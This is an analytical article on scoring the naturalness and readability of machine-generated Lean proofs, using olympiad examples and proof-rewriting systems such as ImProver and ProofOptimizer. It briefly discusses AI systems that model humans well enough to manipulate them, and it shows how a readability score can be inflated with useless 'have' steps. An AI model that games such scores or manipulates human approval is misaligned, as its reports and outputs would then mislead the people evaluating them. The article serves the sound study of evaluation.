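# Measuring the naturalness and readability of machine-generated Lean proofs

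## What a Lean proof is and what a naturalness score is meant to show

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. A naturalness score is any number meant to show how much such a proof resembles one a person would write. These scores matter more as AI systems write more Lean. In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) counted nearly three times as many lines in Tau Ceti, a single AI-written library, as in Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean. Nobody is going to read all of that, and a successful check doesn't show whether a mathematician would learn anything from reading it.

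### From tactics to the kernel

Lean treats a proposition as a type, in the programmer's sense (such as whole number or list of names), and a proof of the proposition as a program of that type. For instance, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Lean checks a proof by checking that the program has the stated type, which is routine for a computer.

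Most people write tactics instead of writing these programs by hand. Tactics are commands that each carry out one or more steps of a proof, and Lean uses them to build the complete derivation, called the proof term. A small trusted part of Lean, the kernel, then checks the proof term, not the tactics. According to the official manual, the Lean Language Reference, a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten soundness, because the kernel still checks whatever term the tactic builds.

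*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) illustrates the two layers with a small theorem about natural numbers: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. Here is one proof.

```lean
example (a b c : Nat) (hab : a ≤ b) (hbc : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c + 1 := by
  have hac : a ≤ c := Nat.le_trans hab hbc
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hac
```

The tactic `have` states an intermediate claim, a ≤ c, and proves it from the two hypotheses by transitivity. The last line uses a library lemma, that anything at most c is also at most c + 1. The same argument fits into one expression:

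```lean
example (a b c : Nat) (hab : a ≤ b) (hbc : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c + 1 :=
  Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hab hbc)
```

Now the transitivity step is inside the other lemma, and a ≤ c is never named. The two proof terms differ slightly. The first contains an extra function, which takes a proof of a ≤ c and completes the argument, along with the proof of a ≤ c passed to it. The second contains only the two lemmas, one inside the other. In both cases the kernel computes the type of the term, checks that it matches the statement, and accepts the proof without grading it. Lean's logic gives no basis for a grade either, because it treats any two proofs of a proposition as interchangeable (this is called proof irrelevance). The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* states that there is "no technical reason to prefer one proof term over another".

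A shorter version of the proof replaces everything after the `:=` with `by omega`. `omega` is an automation tactic, which means it searches for or computes a whole subproof, and it handles this sort of arithmetic alone. It justifies its answer by generating a certificate, a piece of proof term that nobody typed, which the kernel also accepts.

Lean can accept a proof even when the theorem is not the one its author had in mind. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states this explicitly. Lean now ships with several independently written kernels, so an error in one of them is less likely to let a bad proof through, but all of them will accept a correct proof of a misstated theorem.

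A preference between two accepted proofs has to come from outside the kernel, either from readers or from a comparison with other proofs. The usual comparison is with Mathlib, where people review each contribution before it is added. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* gives 285,000 theorems and 770 contributors. Asher and Pellegrino count about 254,000 theorems, definitions and other declarations in 2.4 million lines, excluding material that Lean generates automatically.

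### Natural, readable, idiomatic, short

In *Make lean proofs more readable?*, a thread on Lean's public chat, fzyzcjy (2023) asked why Mathlib's proof of Cantor's theorem was harder to follow than the one in Isabelle, another proof assistant. The theorem implies that no function f from a set to the collection of its subsets reaches every subset. Mathlib's proof was two dense lines. Mario Carneiro, a Mathlib developer, explained that they just apply three lemmas with very cleverly chosen inputs, and he wrote a plainer version. Suppose f does reach every subset. Then some element a is sent to the set of all x that do not belong to f(x), so a belongs to f(a) exactly when it doesn't, which is a contradiction. fzyzcjy found this version readable.

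People wrote both proofs, so both are natural if "natural" means similar to what people write. Only Carneiro's is readable, in the sense that a person can follow it without taking it apart. The Mathlib proof was short, and it was idiomatic in that it fitted the library well enough to be included. Carneiro called it "pretty golfed". Golfing means rewriting a correct proof to make it as short as possible.

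Other proofs also have only some of these properties. A proof that states every small fact with `have` may be easy to follow but look nothing like Mathlib. `by omega` is short, idiomatic and something a human would write, but it gives the reader no argument (though the reader hardly needs one for a ≤ c + 1). Carneiro thought that Mathlib prioritizes usable statements and maintainability over readable proofs. If that is right, a score that rewards similarity to Mathlib rewards similarity to proofs that were not written mainly to be readable.

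"Natural" is the hardest of the four words to define, partly because it has an older technical meaning. In *On the Naturalness of Proofs*, Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Alipour (2018) used it for text that a statistical language model finds easy to predict. They trained models on proofs from two other proof assistants, Coq and HOL Light, and measured the average surprise per token, in bits. A simple model that looks only at the preceding few tokens averaged 3.52 bits for Coq and 2.49 for HOL Light, compared with roughly 6 to 8 for ordinary language. But the HOL Light corpus consisted of kernel traces, which no person wrote. Hellendoorn and colleagues warn against comparing the two corpora directly, since the traces have a tiny vocabulary. Even without that comparison, the HOL Light result shows that machine output can be very predictable without being human-like.

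"What people write" is also hard to define. Asher and Pellegrino call a library human-written if people review every contribution, even if an AI tool drafted some of it. That is sensible in 2026, when few large libraries can be free of AI drafts. But it means a comparison between "human" and "AI" Lean is partly a comparison between reviewed and unreviewed Lean.

### What a prover might have absorbed

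If a prover's output looks human, the prover may have picked up only people's wording and layout, such as how they name hypotheses, when they pause to state a claim, and which tactic they try first. Calling this "absorbed human reasoning" would be generous, since a script can rename every hypothesis in a file without changing the argument.

Resemblance to human proofs would mean more if the prover had adopted human lemmas and strategies, not just human layout. The two proofs of Cantor's theorem look almost nothing alike on the page, yet both use the same set, the elements that lie outside their own image. A score based on layout would rate them as dissimilar. A shared strategy can also mislead, because sometimes there are few ways to prove a statement. Any prover asked for a ≤ c + 1 is likely to use transitivity, whoever trained it and on whatever data. A shared strategy is better evidence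 when several routes exist and the prover keeps taking the one that people take, especially if that route is roundabout.

A prover might also have learned what people find hard. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, looked for this knowledge in language models' internal activations, not in their proofs. They gave problems to 60 models and trained linear probes, which are simple regressions on those activations, to predict each problem's difficulty. On competition problems rated by how often people solved them, the best probe reached a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ratings. On school word problems rated by how often language models solved them, the best reached 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell take this to mean that models represent human difficulty better than machine difficulty. But the two sets contain different problems, which may explain some of the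 gap.

Those models were not Lean provers, and it isn't obvious what the same grasp would look like in a Lean file. It might show in which steps are written out in detail. An author writing for human readers spells out the awkward steps and leaves the easy ones to automation, though this doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts the proof.

One reason to measure the naturalness of machine-generated proofs comes from AI safety. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for caution about AI systems that model people's preferences or other parts of their thinking. If a system has learned what looks good to people, then a person's approval of its output is weaker evidence that the output is good. A system that models people accurately is also closer to being able to manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant give theorem proving as an example of a task independent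 of humans, so a system trained on formal mathematics might be capable while containing little information about people. But they note that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. Mathlib must carry much more, since it records what hundreds of people thought worth proving, what they called it, and how they broke it into pieces. Scoring a prover's proofs for naturalness is one of the easier ways to investigate how much of that information ends up in the prover.

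(The worry about approval is milder in Lean than elsewhere, since the kernel's check of a proof does not depend on anyone's approval. The judgement that the formal statement is the intended one still does.)

### Reliability and validity

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow two social science tests of a measurement and quote a short version of each: "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?"

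A score is reliable if it stays the same when someone measures the same proof again, with another judge or another version of the tools. A judge who gives a proof 3 out of 10 on Monday and 8 on Tuesday is unreliable. A score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Counting tokens gives the same answer every time, but it isn't a valid measure of readability because it would rank the golfed proof of Cantor's theorem above the one people can follow.

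Jacobs and Wallach use a person's height to show how measurement error works. Write the n-th reading as

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where h is the true height and εₙ the error. If the errors scatter around zero, the average of many readings approaches h. If the person keeps their shoes on throughout, every reading includes the heel, and the average settles on h plus the heel however many readings one takes. Repetition cures the first kind of error and does nothing for the second. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, apply this distinction, random against systematic error, to language models that act as judges. They find that researchers have mostly examined whether such judges are consistent, and have looked much less at whether they are right.

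A naturalness score for Lean proofs can easily be consistent without being valid. A program that counts tactics returns the same count on every run, though scores can still change between library versions. Mathlib recently moved from `omega` to a newer tactic, `lia`, which decides the same class of problems, so a score that treats the two as different will shift even though the reasoning hasn't changed. Establishing validity requires an argument that starts from the property the score is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, found that key concepts were often not well defined. A high score on a benchmark with low validity may be uninformative.

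Agreement between naturalness scores is only limited evidence that they measure naturalness. Jacobs and Wallach point out that checking a new measure against one that hasn't been properly validated can give a false sense of security. Two scores that both use Mathlib as their standard will probably agree, possibly only because they share that standard.

### Duller explanations

If a reliable score separates a prover's output from Mathlib, the difference could reflect how the prover reasons. It could also have at least five other causes, most of which Aryal lists as confounds in any comparison with Mathlib.

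The effect of tools on a naturalness score is easy to overlook. With `by omega`, the proof of a ≤ c + 1 is two words of text, but its proof term contains a certificate in omega's own style. The proof looks terse when scored from the text and strange when scored from the proof term, and neither score measures the author's reasoning. To correct for this, Aryal collapses each certificate into a single step and counts again.

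Mathlib has a house style, so a proof can score badly for breaking a convention even when that doesn't make it a worse proof. Mathlib also changes. Comparing several collections of proofs means compiling them all against one version, and proofs written for an older version sometimes fail. Aryal notes that long proofs fail more often, so the proofs that still compile tend to be shorter than those the prover wrote.

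Asher and Pellegrino found that the number of intermediate claims per theorem differs by a factor of seventeen between Mathlib's top-level areas. A prover that worked mostly in an area with many such claims per theorem would look unlike Mathlib as a whole, even if it wrote exactly as Mathlib's contributors do.

A proof's purpose also affects how it is written. A library lemma is meant for reuse, so its author states it generally and keeps it small. Someone who wants to prove one particular theorem, such as a competition problem, has no such reason to do so. Mathlib's community keeps an archive of one-off proofs outside the main library, and Asher and Pellegrino found that the archived proofs are structurally closer to the AI-generated libraries than to Mathlib. The same community writes and reviews both the archive and Mathlib, so authorship can't easily explain this result.

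Finally, a difference in naturalness scores may reflect how much the proofs have been edited, since Mathlib's contributors have revised its proofs for years. Programs can also shorten or restructure a machine-written proof after the prover has finished, so the published version may show the style of the last program that edited it. A fair comparison would use drafts of both human and machine proofs, but Mathlib's current files contain revised versions.

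## Automation and case splits in olympiad proofs

The easiest naturalness scores to compute are counts of how often a proof calls automation and how many cases it splits into. Olympiad problems are good for testing these scores because papers on AI provers sometimes print full solutions, and most solutions are short enough for a person to redo by hand.

### What the tactics do

The descriptions below follow the Lean community's *Automation*, a manual chapter, and for `ring` and `norm_num` Mathlib's own documentation.

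| Tactic | What it does | A goal it closes |
|---|---|---|
| `simp` | rewrites the goal over and over with lemmas marked for simplification | x + 0 = x |
| `ring` | puts both sides of an equation into a standard form and compares them | (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² |
| `norm_num` | evaluates numerical expressions | 2¹⁰ > 1000 |
| `decide` | runs a decision procedure on a statement with no free variables | 2 + 2 ≠ 5 |
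| `omega` | solves linear problems about integers and natural numbers | 2x ≠ 2y + 1 |
| `positivity` | shows that an expression is positive, nonnegative or nonzero by working through its parts | 0 ≤ a³ + a, given 3 < a |
| `linarith` | adds up multiples of known linear inequalities | x < z, given x < y and y < z |
| `nlinarith` | multiplies known inequalities together, then does the same as `linarith` | 0 < xy, given 0 < x and 0 < y |

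`linarith` assumes the opposite of the goal and looks for a contradiction. In one of the manual's examples, the hypotheses are 2x < 3y, −4x + 2z < 0 and 12y − 4z < 0. Four times the first, plus twice the second, plus the third, gives 0 < 0. The hard part is finding the multipliers 4, 2 and 1, which the person writing the proof never sees.

`nlinarith` needs more help. Aniva (2024), answering a question on Lean's public chat, quoted the comments in its source code: it adds the fact that t² ≥ 0 for every square t² in the input, and it adds the product of every pair of known inequalities. Then `linarith` takes over. Often the author also has to supply hints, which are extra facts in square brackets. *Visored* (2026) gives (a + b)⁴ ≤ 8(a⁴ + b⁴) as an example, where the person writing the Lean proof must supply hints such as (a − b)² ≥ 0 and (a² − b²)² ≥ 0. These are enough because

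8(a⁴ + b⁴) − (a + b)⁴ = (a − b)⁴ + 6(a² − b²)².

`nlinarith` can get (a − b)⁴ by multiplying the first hint by itself, and `linarith` can find the 6. So the hints contain most of the idea, but the identity that makes them work is not in the file.

Other tactics turn one goal into many. `interval_cases n` searches the hypotheses for a lower and an upper bound on n. According to Mathlib's documentation, it then calls `fin_cases`, which makes a separate goal for each element of a finite list or set. The Lean community's *Case bash on variables in finite intervals* gives a small example, which is to show that n = 3 or n = 4 given 3 ≤ n and n < 5. The split leaves the goals "3 = 3 or 3 = 4" and "4 = 3 or 4 = 4", and a single instruction to run `simp` on all goals closes both.

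### Three scores on a small example

Three simple scores follow from this:

- the automation rate, which is automation calls divided by tactic steps;
- the split size, which is the number of goals a split creates;
- the same-tactic share, which is the largest fraction of those goals that any one tactic closes.

Take the fact that a square leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4. One proof checks all four remainders:

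```lean
example (n : ℕ) : n^2 % 4 = 0 ∨ n^2 % 4 = 1 := by
  have h : n % 4 = 0 ∨ n % 4 = 1 ∨ n % 4 = 2 ∨ n % 4 = 3 := by omega
  rcases h with h | h | h | h <;> simp [Nat.pow_mod, h]
```

Here `rcases` makes four goals and `<;>` runs `simp` on each. Another proof uses parity:

```lean
example (n : ℕ) : n^2 % 4 = 0 ∨ n^2 % 4 = 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ | ⟨k, hk⟩ := Nat.even_or_odd n
  · left
    rw [hk, show (k + k)^2 = 4 * k^2 by ring]
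    omega
  · right
    rw [hk, show (2 * k + 1)^2 = 4 * (k^2 + k) + 1 by ring]
    omega
```

The enumeration has four tactic steps, two of them automation (`omega` and `simp`), for an automation rate of 0.50. The parity proof has nine steps, four of them automation, for a rate of 0.44. The same-tactic share is 1 in both. Only the split size differs much, at four in the enumeration and two in the parity proof.

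The main difference between the proofs is that the parity proof explains why the theorem is true, and none of this reflects that. The parity proof also shows more than the theorem states. An odd square is 4k(k + 1) + 1, and either k or k + 1 is even, so every odd square leaves remainder 1 on division by 8. Someone with only the enumeration would have to start again with eight cases to show this.

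The scores also vary with how steps are counted. In the enumeration, `simp` appears once in the text but runs four times, and counting every run raises the automation rate from 0.50 to 0.71. `decide` can check the same four remainders in one call, with no visible split. Asher and Pellegrino define tactic steps on the proof after Lean has processed it, including nested steps, which at least settles what goes in the denominator. A count from the proof term would also include certificates, a problem Aryal corrects for.

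Somebody also has to decide which tactics count as automation and update the list whenever a tactic such as `lia` replaces an older one. There is no single human rate to compare with, either. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *The Network Structure of Mathlib* that the frequency of tactics such as `simp`, `rw` and `omega` varies between areas of mathematics.

### A triangle inequality, proved twice

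Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) takes the side lengths a, b and c of a triangle and asks for a proof that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0.

Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, a talk at the mathematics institute ICERM on 27 April 2025, set an AI-generated Lean proof of this inequality beside one of her own. She took her AI examples from recent papers and chose not to name the systems. One published AI proof of the problem is in *MA-LoT* (2025), which describes a prover that revises its drafts in response to Lean's error messages. In the theorem statement, hypothesis `h₀` is that all three sides are positive, and `h₁`, `h₂` and `h₃` are the triangle inequalities c < a + b, b < a + c and a < b + c. The proof is:

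```lean
  have h₄ : 0 ≤ (a - b)^2 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
  have h₅ : 0 ≤ (b - c)^2 := sq_nonneg (b - c)
  have h₆ : 0 ≤ (c - a)^2 := sq_nonneg (c - a)
  nlinarith [mul_pos h₀.1 h₀.2.1, mul_pos h₀.2.1 h₀.2.2,
    mul_pos h₀.2.2 h₀.1,
    mul_pos (sub_pos.mpr h₁) (sub_pos.mpr h₂),
    mul_pos (sub_pos.mpr h₂) (sub_pos.mpr h₃),
    mul_pos (sub_pos.mpr h₃) (sub_pos.mpr h₁)]
```

The first three hints are that ab, bc and ca are positive. The other three are that products such as (a + b − c)(a + c − b) are positive, which follows from the triangle inequalities. The reader has to work out the rest of the proof.

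Macbeth's alternative starts from the expression

(a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)² + (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)².

Each bracket like a + b − c is positive in a triangle, and squares are never negative, so the sum is visibly nonnegative. Her remaining instruction is "Expand and halve it": the sum is exactly twice the expression in the problem. At a = 2, b = 2, c = 1, the problem's expression is 0 + 4 − 2 = 2, and twice that is 4. Macbeth's sum is 3 + 0 + 1, also 4. (One numerical check doesn't prove an identity, of course, but `ring` does.)

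With the same theorem statement, her argument can go into Lean like this:

```lean
  have hc : 0 < a + b - c := by linarith
  have hb : 0 < c + a - b := by linarith
  have ha : 0 < b + c - a := by linarith
  have key : 0 ≤ (c - a)^2 * (a + b - c) * (c + a - b)
      + (a - b)^2 * (b + c - a) * (a + b - c)
      + (b - c)^2 * (c + a - b) * (b + c - a) := by positivity
  linarith
```

This version has nine tactic steps, five of which are automation calls, for a rate of 0.56. The AI proof has four steps, one of which is an automation call, for a rate of 0.25. If a low rate is supposed to indicate a readable proof, it ranks these two proofs in the wrong order. The rate also depends heavily on layout. Moving the three squares in the AI proof into the list of hints would leave a single step, `nlinarith`, and raise the rate to 1, though `nlinarith` would use the same facts.

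The two proofs may even be the same argument. The problem's expression is exactly half the sum of (a + b − c)(a + c − b)(c − a)² and the two matching products for the other pairs, and the AI proof contains all of these factors. `nlinarith` could therefore have found Macbeth's identity, although the text doesn't record which combination it used.

There is little reason to think the prover knew the identity. It seems to have listed all the squares of differences and all the products of positive quantities, including ab, bc and ca, which the identity doesn't need. The nine facts make 36 pairs, and `nlinarith` selects which to use. The plan that the model wrote before this proof doesn't mention the identity either. It mentions rearranging terms, substitution and some well-known inequalities, and it wrongly calls the expression symmetric in a, b and c. (The value is 16 at (2, 3, 4) and 34 at (3,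 2, 4).) People also try squares of differences, so the prover may have picked up that habit from human proofs. But it may instead have learned the habit because it helps `nlinarith` succeed, and we can't tell which from this proof.

Macbeth's version also makes it easy to see when equality holds. The original problem asks for this, but *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) points out that miniF2F, a widely used benchmark of formal competition problems, leaves it out of the Lean statement. The brackets in the identity are strictly positive, so the sum is zero only if all three squares are zero, which means a = b = c. A reader of the AI proof would have to find the identity before they could conclude this.

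### When people enumerate

A large case split may not be a better sign of a machine-written proof than an automation call, because people using Lean don't have to write out dozens of cases by hand.

One of Macbeth's other examples was a 1987 problem from the AIME, an American competition, about integers x and y with

y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517.

In her cleaned-up version of an AI proof, she notes that y² ≤ 517, so y lies between −22 and 22, and then writes "Now case-bash," which means checking 45 cases. Someone working on paper would more likely rewrite the equation as (3x² + 1)(y² − 10) = 507 and go through the factors of 507, which leaves very little to check. The enumeration is still a sensible Lean proof, because the reader only has to understand the bound on y and the computer checks the cases.

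Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, provides more human examples, written without help from language models. One lemma assigns each of two numbers a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1, with the two coefficients different, and Tan checks all six possibilities. Another proof shows that no nonempty proper subset of four particular numbers sums to zero. It calls `grind`, a general-purpose automation tactic, on each of the 14 subsets. The same-tactic share is 1, as it would be for a brute-force machine proof.

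People seem to enumerate cases when the list is obviously complete and no individual case is instructive. They tolerate more cases in Lean. Macbeth argues more generally in *Algorithm and abstraction in formal mathematics* (2024) that good style in formal mathematics differs from good style in prose, partly in how it uses computation. A fair baseline for split size would therefore be Lean proofs written by people, preferably of similar theorems. Compared with textbook solutions, a prover would look strange for doing what human experts in Lean also do.

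### Few steps, each with a precise job

Macbeth recommended proofs with rather few steps, each calling a standard algorithm with a precise scope, and described this style as "hard to write but easy to read" for humans. She was not asking provers to use less automation. The triangle proof is an example of this style, since `positivity` does one recognisable job and the last `linarith` only expands and halves.

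Her solution to a 1990 AIME problem goes further. It clears denominators, then derives (x − 13)(x + 3) = 0 with a Gröbner basis calculation, a standard way to check whether one polynomial equation follows from others. A reader who knows what the calculation is for can follow the proof without seeing the algebra.

As of April 2025, she had not seen many AI-generated Lean proofs in this style, or even many that made much use of its key tactics. She also found that much of one AI solution was irrelevant, because the model did not understand how much `linarith` and `simp` could do unaided, and she called this a common theme in her earlier examples. (She chose the proofs mostly to criticise them, so they don't show how common the fault was.)

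Macbeth suggested several reasons. Developers had trained these systems only to produce proofs, with no reward for short or good ones. Some of the tactics were fairly new; `positivity` and `polyrith`, which does the Gröbner basis calculation, both date from 2022. People rarely write this way in ordinary mathematical prose, so a model wouldn't learn it there. And `polyrith` replaces itself in the file with the proof it has found, which may keep it out of Lean training data. For the same reason, a count of tactic names in finished files will miss `polyrith` however often people use it.

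If she is right about the training data, the lack of this style is weak evidence about a prover's reasoning. A model's training data could include plenty of human mathematics but no proofs that end with a Gröbner basis call.

Models relied on `nlinarith` even before the systems she discussed. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) reports a model that proved another triangle inequality, from the 1964 IMO, with one `nlinarith` call and a list of hints. The list includes both (a − c)² ≥ 0 and (c − a)² ≥ 0, which are the same fact.

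Proofs from around the time of the talk and soon after mostly fit her description. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), from the same month, includes an olympiad solution with eleven consecutive intermediate claims ending in (q − 3)(r − 3) = 5. Six of the eleven have the same proof, `ring_nf`, which rewrites expressions in standard form, followed by `nlinarith`. Each of those six only rearranges the equation before it. `linarith` can get from the first equation to the last in one step, so the prover clearly wrote out steps that its tools did not need.

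*Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (July 2025) includes a proof that calls `nlinarith` repeatedly with long lists of squares. Some of the calls are inside `try`, which lets the proof continue if they fail, so a count of automation calls in the text may include some that did nothing. These are single examples. Estimating how often newer provers use automation would require a larger collection, such as the OpenAI proofs that Aryal studies.

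### Tactic choice in a 2026 formalisation

By late 2026 at least one critic of AI-written Lean, Tan, had different complaints. Tan's library deals with Ramaekers's conjecture, which is about lists of integers that sum to zero and in which no two share a common factor. The library formalises an existing disproof for lists of five or more integers. In September 2026 Tom Adamczewski published a disproof for lists of four, with Lean code written entirely by language models, mainly GPT-6 Astra. Tan added this disproof to the library by hand and drew three guidelines from the changes the code needed.

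It helps to write canonical definitions, meaning ones that cause the least trouble in later proofs, and to write short definitions out in place instead of naming them. The AI code named the function that sends u to u − 8, and even the one that sends u to itself. Tactics such as `ring` can't work with the expressions behind those names until the author unfolds them, so each name adds steps to later proofs.

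The third guideline is "Use all tactics in moderation." Tan pairs common tactics with sentences from informal proofs. `ring` corresponds to saying that the goal is true by algebraic rearrangement, and `simp` to saying that simplifying gives the result, with the details left to the reader. On this view, the best tactic does exactly what its sentence describes, because that shows the reader most clearly how the proof works. This is close to Macbeth's "precise scope", and it suggests that the long `nlinarith` calls are a problem because no comparable sentence shows the reader which of the products matter.

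One of Tan's rewrites concerns a hypothesis `hq`, which states that q < 9/8 in the extended reals (the real numbers together with plus and minus infinity). The proof needs the same inequality in the ordinary reals. The AI code stated it as a new claim:

```lean
have hq' : q < (9 / 8 : ℝ) := EReal.coe_lt_coe_iff.mp hq
```

Tan converted the existing hypothesis instead:

```lean
rw [EReal.coe_lt_coe_iff] at hq
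```

Both lines use the same lemma, but `have` normally introduces a new fact, whereas `rw` shows that an existing one is changing form, and Tan's version leaves the reader one fewer name to track. The improvement is small, and Tan is comparing a single AI-written repository with Tan's own library, so it would be rash to generalise about GPT-6 Astra from it. The change would lower a count of intermediate claims by one but would not affect the automation rate, because neither line calls an automation tactic.

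## Programs that rewrite proofs to improve a score: ImProver and ProofOptimizer

Tan edited the AI-written code by hand, but programs can also rewrite proofs. They take a proof that Lean already accepts and look for another accepted proof of the same theorem with a better score. Researchers built these programs to make libraries easier to maintain and to produce better training data. The programs are also a good way to test the scores, because if a program can change a proof's score a lot without changing the argument, we can't learn much about the argument from the score.

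### ImProver

*ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2025) describes an early program of this kind, built around GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI. The program first runs the proof through Lean, records the facts and goals at each step, and adds them to the proof as comments, because a tactic's text often doesn't show what it achieved. GPT-4o then receives the annotated proof, a description of the score, ten examples of proofs rewritten to improve that score, and relevant passages from Mathlib and a Lean textbook.

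GPT-4o writes three candidates, and Lean checks them. ImProver selects the correct candidate with the best score, or an incorrect one if none is correct. It sends that candidate back to GPT-4o with any error messages, for five rounds in all. If no round produces a correct improvement, ImProver returns the original proof.

The program can work with any score that a computer can calculate. Ahuja and colleagues tested three:

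- length, which is the number of tactics;
- the declarative score, which is the number of `have` tactics with an explicitly written statement, divided by the number of all tactics;
- a mixed score, which gives −1 for every tactic and +5 for every `have` of that kind.

A `have` counts only if it states explicitly what it proves. Under the mixed score, each one that counts improves the score by 4 overall, enough to offset four other tactics.

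The declarative score is a stand-in for readability. The abstract of the 2024 version of *ImProver* gave the goal as "readable" proofs, and the 2025 version changed this to "declaratively structured". The instructions to GPT-4o still equate the two, though some people consider a large number of `have` steps a fault.

People wrote all the proofs in the main tests. These tests used 72 theorems from the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, 26 from Compfiles (a collection of olympiad solutions), and 43 from one area of Mathlib.

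| Source | Average cut in tactics | Proofs shortened | Average gain in declarative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics in Lean* | 30.5% | 50.0% | 13.5 points |
| Compfiles | 18.9% | 34.6% | 5.7 points |
| Mathlib | 6.2% | 11.5% | 4.6 points |
| All | 21.0% | 35.4% | 9.3 points |

These averages count a failure as zero. When ImProver did shorten a proof, it removed 55% of the tactics on average. GPT-4o alone shortened proofs by an average of only 3.7% and gained 2.2 points.

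Ahuja and colleagues attribute the low Mathlib figures to harder theorems. But Mathlib's contributors had already shortened many of its proofs, so there was probably less to remove.

### One proof, before and after

One of the textbook exercises concerns a finite group G with a normal subgroup H and another subgroup K. If H and K share only the identity, and |G| = |H| · |K|, then K is isomorphic to the quotient G/H. Writing π for the map from G to G/H, the textbook's proof is:

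```lean
  apply MulEquiv.ofBijective (π.restrict K)
  rw [bijective_iff_injective_and_card]
  constructor
  · rw [← ker_eq_bot_iff, π.ker_restrict K]
    simp [h]
  · symm
    exact aux_card_eq h'
```

With the declarative score as its target, ImProver turned this into the proof below, shown with explanatory comments:

```lean
  -- first half: the map is injective
  have injectivity : Function.Injective (π.restrict K) := by
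    rw [← ker_eq_bot_iff, π.ker_restrict K]
    simp [h]
  -- second half: the sizes agree
  have card_eq : card (G ⧸ H) = card K := by
    exact aux_card_eq h'
  -- put the two halves together
  apply MulEquiv.ofBijective (π.restrict K)
  rw [bijective_iff_injective_and_card]
  constructor
  exact injectivity
  symm
  exact card_eq
```

Both proofs restrict π to K. The restricted map is injective because only the identity of K lies in H. Since K and G/H are finite and have the same size, an injective map between them is a bijection. ImProver moved the two halves of this argument to the front and named them, but used the same lemmas.

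Editing the proof by hand can raise the score further. The last four lines can become `exact ⟨injectivity, card_eq.symm⟩`, and `card_eq` doesn't need its `by exact`. The third column below shows the proof with both changes.

| | Textbook | ImProver | ImProver, tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| `have` with a written statement | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Declarative score | 0 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
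| Mixed score | −7 | −1 | 3 |

ImProver's version is arguably a bit easier to read, since it states that the map is injective before showing why. But the tightened version scores more than 50% higher with the same two claims, only because the score is divided by the number of tactics and the tightened version has fewer.

The score is also easy to cheat. Adding n copies of `have : True := trivial` to the textbook proof raises its declarative score from 0 to n/(n + 7), so seven copies give 0.5 and 63 give 0.9. The mixed score rises by 4 with each copy and has no upper limit. Ahuja and colleagues warn about useless `have` steps like these and gave the model human-written examples partly to discourage them. They call their scores "intentionally simplistic" and leave designing better ones to later work.

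Rewriting a proof for length can lower its declarative score. One Compfiles lemma for a 2022 IMO problem is that, under a symmetric relation in which everyone has exactly one partner, your partner's partner is you. ImProver cut the proof from twelve tactics to six by removing three named facts, two of which had written statements. The argument stayed the same, applying the uniqueness of partners twice. The declarative score fell from 2/12 to 0, and the mixed score fell from −2 to −6 even though the proof was half as long.

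### ProofOptimizer

ImProver's test proofs were fairly short, but provers can write much longer ones. ByteDance's Seed-Prover produced a 4,357-line proof of the first problem of the 2025 IMO, with sixteen times as many characters as its proof in ordinary language.

In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) blame training that rewards only correctness, as Macbeth does. In reinforcement learning, a prover attempts a theorem, Lean checks the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely, so a proof with forty useless steps gets the same reward as a proof with none. This explains why training doesn't remove the useless steps, but not why the prover writes them in the first place. Presumably it writes them because an extra fact or tactic sometimes makes a proof succeed and rarely makes one fail.

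ProofOptimizer is a language model with 7 billion parameters that shortens Lean proofs. Gu and colleagues had no large collection of long proofs paired with shorter human versions, so they built their training data from problems with ordinary-language solutions. They had a model turn each solution into a Lean outline, usually of two to ten steps, and made each step a separate theorem. After they discarded the trivial ones, 307,000 theorems remained. An existing prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, proved 145,000 of them, and they used these proofs for training.

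Training then ran in rounds. The model wrote four shorter versions of each proof, Lean rejected the wrong ones, and the shortest correct version went into the next round. The model trained on pairs in which the new proof was at least 20% shorter than the old one. Gu and colleagues also trained a version by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R(x, y) = (|x| − |y|) / |x|

for replacing proof x by a correct proof y that is no longer than x, and 0 otherwise. Here |x| is the number of tokens (roughly, words and symbols) in x. Comments and line breaks don't count, and a long name costs no more than a short one. So nobody had to show the model what a good proof looks like, but nothing in the reward refers to readability either.

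To shorten a new proof, the system first deletes tactics that Lean reports as doing nothing. The model then writes many candidate proofs, and the shortest correct one becomes the starting point for the next round. The system ran eight rounds on the two benchmarks below, with 64 candidates per proof in each of the first six rounds and 1,024 in each of the last two. PutnamBench consists of problems from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates.

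| Proofs | Number | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Average reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (Goedel-Prover-V2) | 194 | 334 | 75 | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench (Goedel-Prover-V2) | 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% |
| IMO 2025 (Seed-Prover) | 4 | 22,665 | 11,737 | 49.9% |

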